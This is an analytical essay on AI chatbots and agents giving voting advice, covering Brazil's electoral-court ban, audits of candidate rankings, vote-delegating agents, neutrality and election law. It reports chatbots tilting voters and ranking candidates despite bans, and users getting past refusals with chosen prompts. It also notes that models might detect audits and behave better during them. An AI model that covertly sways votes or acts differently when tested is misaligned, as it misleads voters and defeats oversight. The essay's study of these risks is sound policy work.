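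Those averages make the ban look less effective than it was. Meta AI's rate rose from 0% to 100%, probably because Meta had replaced its Llama model with a new one in April. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. The figures seem to be based on about eleven answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91% amounts to one answer. ITS Rio also counted any ordering of candidates as a ranking. When asked for the best candidate, Claude declined to name one but then described the candidates in order of their standing in the polls, which would count as a ranking.

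By October the chatbots seem to have become more careful. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) describes a survey by FGV, a Brazilian university, in which the chatbots avoided recommending a candidate. But when an answer named both President Lula and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula came first 98.7% of the time. Caparroz cautions that this isn't a sign of political preference, and an incumbent president is an obvious choice to name first. The order could still matter, since candidates listed first on a ballot tend to gain a few votes in races that people know little about. A developer could easily remove that advantage by taking every candidate from the official register and shuffling the list for each user.

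Users can often get around a chatbot's refusal to pick a candidate. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that some chatbots suggested candidates in an August study by the campaign group Eko. In September, an advisory unit of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior". The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) calls that assessment generous because the eight chatbots in one study could still pick a candidate when given the right prompt.

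A refusal that works also deprives voters of useful advice. In Atkinson and Saproza's German test, this loss would be greatest for the voters least interested in politics, who had the most to gain from Gemini's advice.

A chatbot that presents both sides is more helpful to voters than one that refuses to answer. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that a short instruction to stay neutral made answers seem less slanted to American readers. This method works better for a yes-or-no ballot measure than for a race with a dozen candidates, where someone must decide which candidates to include. ITS Rio found that few chatbots mentioned candidates with low poll numbers, such as Samara Martins. A chatbot could treat Lula and Bolsonaro equally and still disadvantage the other candidates.

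Asking users more questions can reduce the open share. If an interview cut it from 50% to 25% in the rent-cap example, the shift under delegation would fall from 2 points to 1. AI Frontiers suggests that an agent guess its user's position on a new question and then check the guess with her, which would show the agent how often it needs to ask and the user how far to trust it. The evidence is thin and rests mostly on two Stanford students and a few dozen interviews on the discussion site Habermolt. The developer also writes the questions, so it could still influence votes through their wording. A user who says yes to "protecting tenants" might say no to "government price controls", and either answer could settle her vote on the rent cap.

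Showing users the reasons for a recommendation may not be enough to help them reject bad advice. In experiments by Fisher and colleagues and by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, neither noticing a bias nor being warned about it protected people. Reasons might even make users follow the advice more often, because fact-filled arguments are the most persuasive kind. A more specific warning may work better. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall proposes that assistants tell users when a small change in a proposal's wording would reverse the recommendation. That would expose fragile recommendations, but a model that recommended voting no whatever the wording would never trigger the warning.

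A confirmation step lets people who delegate lower the follow rate by rejecting votes, but how far it falls depends on how many of them check. Few users revised their agents' opinions on Habermolt. If the same share corrected their open votes, the 2-point shift would fall only to about 1.8 points. An agent could reduce the shift further by asking for separate approval of the votes its instructions don't settle, so that a user sees the five doubtful items instead of all forty.

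Hall also proposes that companies offer models with a range of ideologies instead of one supposedly neutral model. People who chose a model close to their own views would get answers close to how they would have voted anyway, so the developer would shift their votes less. But probably few people would choose, judging by how few investors pick a voting policy for their funds, and everyone else would still get the default.

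### When an agent should abstain

An agent that votes on a user's behalf can be designed to abstain unless the user's instructions settle how to vote. This leaves the developer no undecided votes to influence, but it also reduces the number of voters, possibly more on one side than the other.

Suppose ten million people are evenly split on the rent cap, and one million from each side delegate to the model. Supporters have given their agents clearer instructions than opponents have.

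| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Users who delegate | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Votes their instructions settle | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Votes the agents withhold | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Votes from everyone else | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Total votes cast | 4,600,000 | 4,400,000 |

With the agents abstaining on the million open votes, the cap gets 51.1% of the vote instead of 50%, although no agent cast a vote its user would have opposed. If the agents had filled in those votes with a 20-point tilt towards yes, the cap would have got 52%. Abstention therefore distorts the result less here, but with these numbers it would distort it more than voting if the tilt were below about 11 points.

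The fair comparison depends on what those users would have done without an agent. Many voters already leave obscure items blank. If the people behind the million withheld votes would have skipped the question anyway, abstention gives the same result as an ordinary election, and a model that votes for them changes it. If they would have voted, abstention takes their votes away. Users who find it hardest to put their preferences into words are likely to lose the most, and they may also share other political interests.

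Voting rules can also make an abstention count against a proposal. Some companies require a majority of all shares present, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Suppose a DAO requires 10% of tokens to take part, holders of 8% vote themselves, and agents control the votes of another 3%. If the agents don't cast two thirds of their votes, participation is 9% and the proposal fails. Where recorded abstentions count towards the quorum, an agent can avoid this by recording an abstention instead of not voting.

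The best compromise is probably for the agent to return the question to the user with a deadline, and abstain if she doesn't answer. The developer should then publish how many votes its agents withheld on each item, so people can see whether those abstentions could have changed the outcome.

### Whether an assistant can be neutral

Most of these designs aim at neutrality, which some researchers consider impossible. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) traces the argument to the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished three kinds of neutrality. On the rent cap, an assistant is *procedurally* neutral if it applies the same rules to supporters and opponents. It is neutral in *aim* if its developer isn't trying to help either side, and neutral in *effect* if using it leaves support for the cap unchanged. Rawls thought that no institution could be neutral in all three ways, and that neutrality of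 effect was impossible because schools and other institutions inevitably influence which views spread.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) applies such arguments to AI developers. Any answer on a political topic takes some kind of position, and so does silence. Models also learn from text that people wrote and other people selected. It is often impossible even to check whether an answer is neutral, because the person checking needs a standard of neutrality that others may reject.

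The tilt in the formula measures neutrality of effect, and the sceptics are right about this kind of neutrality. Even correcting a voter's mistake about the cap counts as tilt if she then changes her vote, so no sensible rule can require a tilt of exactly zero.

Reducing a model's tilt is worthwhile even if no one can eliminate it. Cutting the tilt from 20 points to 2 cuts the shift by nine tenths. *Embracing Contradiction* similarly draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who treated neutrality as a matter of degree. It describes eight ways to approximate neutrality, including refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, disclosing how a system works and offering users a variety of models. Researchers tried these on nine models with 7,314 political queries and found that they were practical but involved trade-offs, such as between usefulness and fairness.

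Procedural neutrality is the easiest of the three to check from outside, but it can still leave a large bias. On the Swiss referendums, Grok treated left and right alike but rejected nearly every proposal. A developer needs to apply equal rules to both sides and measure how those rules affect votes.

### Checks from outside

Publishing a system prompt, with a log of every change, makes it riskier for a developer to tilt the model deliberately because outsiders can see the edits. The New York Times could measure the effect of xAI's edits to Grok because it had the prompts to test. A log is easy to keep, although it may help people who want to get around a model's safeguards. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show changes made in training. Anyone reading Meta's system prompts in April 2026 would still have needed to test the new model to learn that it had started ranking candidates.

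In July 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE, 2026) ordered providers with more than five million monthly users in the country to file a compliance plan by 16 August, seven weeks before the vote. Providers had to describe their safeguards against recommending candidates and say how often they would test those safeguards before and during the campaign. Under the order, a provider's own word isn't enough to prove compliance, and the court could order a technical audit.

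The plan that OpenAI (2026) filed shows how much such a document can leave out. Its public version describes the training, automated filters and human review meant to keep ChatGPT from taking sides. But much of the neutrality section sets rules for users, such as a ban on mass-producing campaign messages, which does little about the model's own bias. Only the court receives the detailed results of OpenAI's attempts to break its safeguards. OpenAI argues that publishing these details would help people evade the safeguards. That is a fair reason to withhold the methods, but a weaker reason to withhold how often the model took a side.

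The plan's main scope also excludes products that other businesses build on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI says it doesn't control them. Those businesses are responsible for their own compliance, but many will have fewer than five million users and won't have to file anything unless the court asks. So a bias from training could reach voters through dozens of small products without appearing in any plan.

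Repeated audits can find a tilt whatever its cause. An auditor who tested Meta AI only in March would have concluded that it never ranked candidates. ITS Rio used a new free account on each service, which makes them easier to compare but misses how months of a user's history might change a chatbot's answers. The Princeton audit used people's own accounts, which is closer to what voters see. Real accounts also make it harder for a developer to recognise the test and behave better during it.

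Such an audit needs about 1,000 independent answers to measure, to within 3 percentage points, how often a chatbot favours one side. That is roughly ninety times as many as ITS Rio collected from each chatbot in May. Asking the same question 1,000 times from one account won't work, because the answers will be nearly identical.

If developers give notice of changes, auditors know when to test again. Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, gave providers 48 hours to report a substantial change that affects their plan, and exempted routine updates. But a developer could regard almost any new release as routine, and the notice goes to the court rather than the public. A stricter rule could freeze models in the last weeks of a campaign, but it would need an exception for repairs. Without one, if a rogue employee made another edit like the one that had Grok talking about "white genocide", the developer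 couldn't undo it until after the vote.

An organisation that accepts votes from agents can also cap the share that comes from any one model. The largest possible shift is then the cap multiplied by the tilt, so with a 5% cap, a model with a 20-point tilt could shift the result by at most 1 point. The organisation could use Karge's threshold to set the cap, which would be about 9% where the right answer leads by 10 points. But it usually can't tell which model a vote came from, so it would have to rely on what members or developers report. It would also have to move agents above the cap to another model, because discarding their votes would punish members for choosing a popular product.

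US law may already bar AI models from casting any votes in public elections. In *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, the law professor Frazier imagines a state that lets residents have an AI clone fill in their ballots, and a losing candidate who sues. Frazier thinks the US Constitution forbids counting any vote that a human hasn't explicitly cast. The state's counterarguments include its power over how elections are run and the use of proxy voting in colonial America. Even if Frazier is right, a voter might satisfy the rule by approving forty of the model's choices with one tap, which would leave nearly every decision to the model.

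### Why competition fails when rivals share a tilt

More competition lowers each developer's usage share and can make opposite tilts cancel out. Hall imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80% of the votes at company meetings. With equal shares, each would supply about 27% of all votes, roughly as many as the proxy adviser ISS did in Malenko and Shen's study. But if all three always had the same tilt, they would move results as far as a single system with 80% of the votes.

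AFP's test in Brazil gives a small example of a tilt shared by competing developers' models. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all put Flávio Bolsonaro last or left him out. He went on to win 47% in the first round, ahead of Lula's 45% (Harrison and Leme, 2026, *Poll Tracker*). AFP's test was a single question, asked six months before the election, but a voter who compared these chatbots or switched between them would have found the same tilt.

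Competition can also work against the other remedies. A chatbot that declines to recommend, asks ten questions first or leaves half of the ballot to the user is less convenient than one that just answers. If users prefer convenience, a careful developer loses them to a less careful one. A legal duty that applies to every developer would remove that disadvantage, which is the best argument for regulating the design of voting advice.

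### What the law covers

Brazil's ban is the most direct law on AI voting advice, but its penalties are weak. The resolution sets no specific sanction for recommending a candidate. Election lawyer Diogo Rais told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, though a company could contest the amount. A provider that files no compliance plan goes on a public list, comes under closer supervision and can't register to sell political promotion, which OpenAI doesn't sell. The free-expression group ARTIGO 19 (2026) found that the final text improved on the draft but left ambiguities and gaps for the courts to resolve.

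The EU's AI Act is broader. Annex III, point 8(b), classes AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used for influencing" the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027, after France's presidential election that spring.

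They may or may not apply to a general assistant, because under the Act a system's intended use depends on what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI bans campaigning with ChatGPT and says it trains the model not to promote political positions, so it can argue that influencing votes isn't an intended use. They are more likely to apply to a chatbot built to match voters with parties, although its provider could argue that it only informs voters. A business that turns a general assistant into a tool for persuading voters would take on the provider's duties. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include harm to democratic processes. That duty applies regardless of intended use, but it contains no specific rule about voting advice.

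EU rules on political advertising, which have applied in full since October 2025, require labels that show who paid for a political message and limit the use of personal data to target it. They mainly cover paid messages and messages that a campaign produces. An ordinary chatbot answer is neither, so the rules don't cover political bias that arises in training. They would matter if a party could pay for favourable placement in an answer, which OpenAI's advertising policy currently forbids.

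The United States has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. They can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing material such as system prompts or evaluations. The order doesn't apply to the assistants that voters use at home, but training one model for all customers may be cheaper for a developer than keeping a separate one for the government.

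### Who decides what counts as neutral

A government that defines neutrality gains some of the influence it takes from developers. It may gain more than any of them had, because a regulator can change every model's answers at once, while a developer controls only its own model. A rule that moved all models' answers by 4 points would shift the result as far as a developer with a fifth of the users could by moving its own model's answers by 20 points. Users could not avoid the tilt by switching models, and the people who write the rule may be running for re-election.

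Trump's order requires neutrality but also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which is itself a partisan judgement. A later president could keep the requirement and change the example.

In Brazil the worry is about judges. The TSE barred former president Jair Bolsonaro from running for office, then wrote the rules on what chatbots could tell voters about his son Flávio. João Victor Archegas, a lawyer at the institute behind the ITS Rio audit, told Courthouse News in *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* that the new rules effectively make the court a regulator of digital platforms. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor, called the court's power to regulate AI "largely uncharted territory" because no clear legislation covers it. The ban on disfavouring anyone "indirectly" is also vague enough to cover a true statement about a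 candidate's criminal record, so a cautious company may refuse to discuss the candidates at all.

Defenders of the court reply that somebody has to act before the election, and that legislatures are slow and many of their members are candidates. One of the court's ministers argues in the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) that delegated powers let the court act faster than ordinary lawmaking could. The election lawyer Fernando Neisser told Courthouse News that Brazil gave elections to the judiciary in 1932 because politicians had a direct interest in the results. The court's membership changes every two years and nobody serves more than four years, which makes it harder for one group to entrench itself. Neisser also said that the court's resolutions can't create new crimes or penalties.

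A more general reply is that when neutrality is unregulated, developers decide in private what counts as neutral, and voters can't remove them. People can at least read a public rule and challenge it in court. This is a good argument for some regulation, but it doesn't justify letting officials judge individual answers.

Procedural rules carry much less of the risk. A legislature can require developers to publish their prompts, give auditors access, report how often their models favour each side and announce new releases before an election, without saying what a good answer is. Likewise, a judge needs no opinion about who should win to check whether a chatbot listed every registered candidate in random order.
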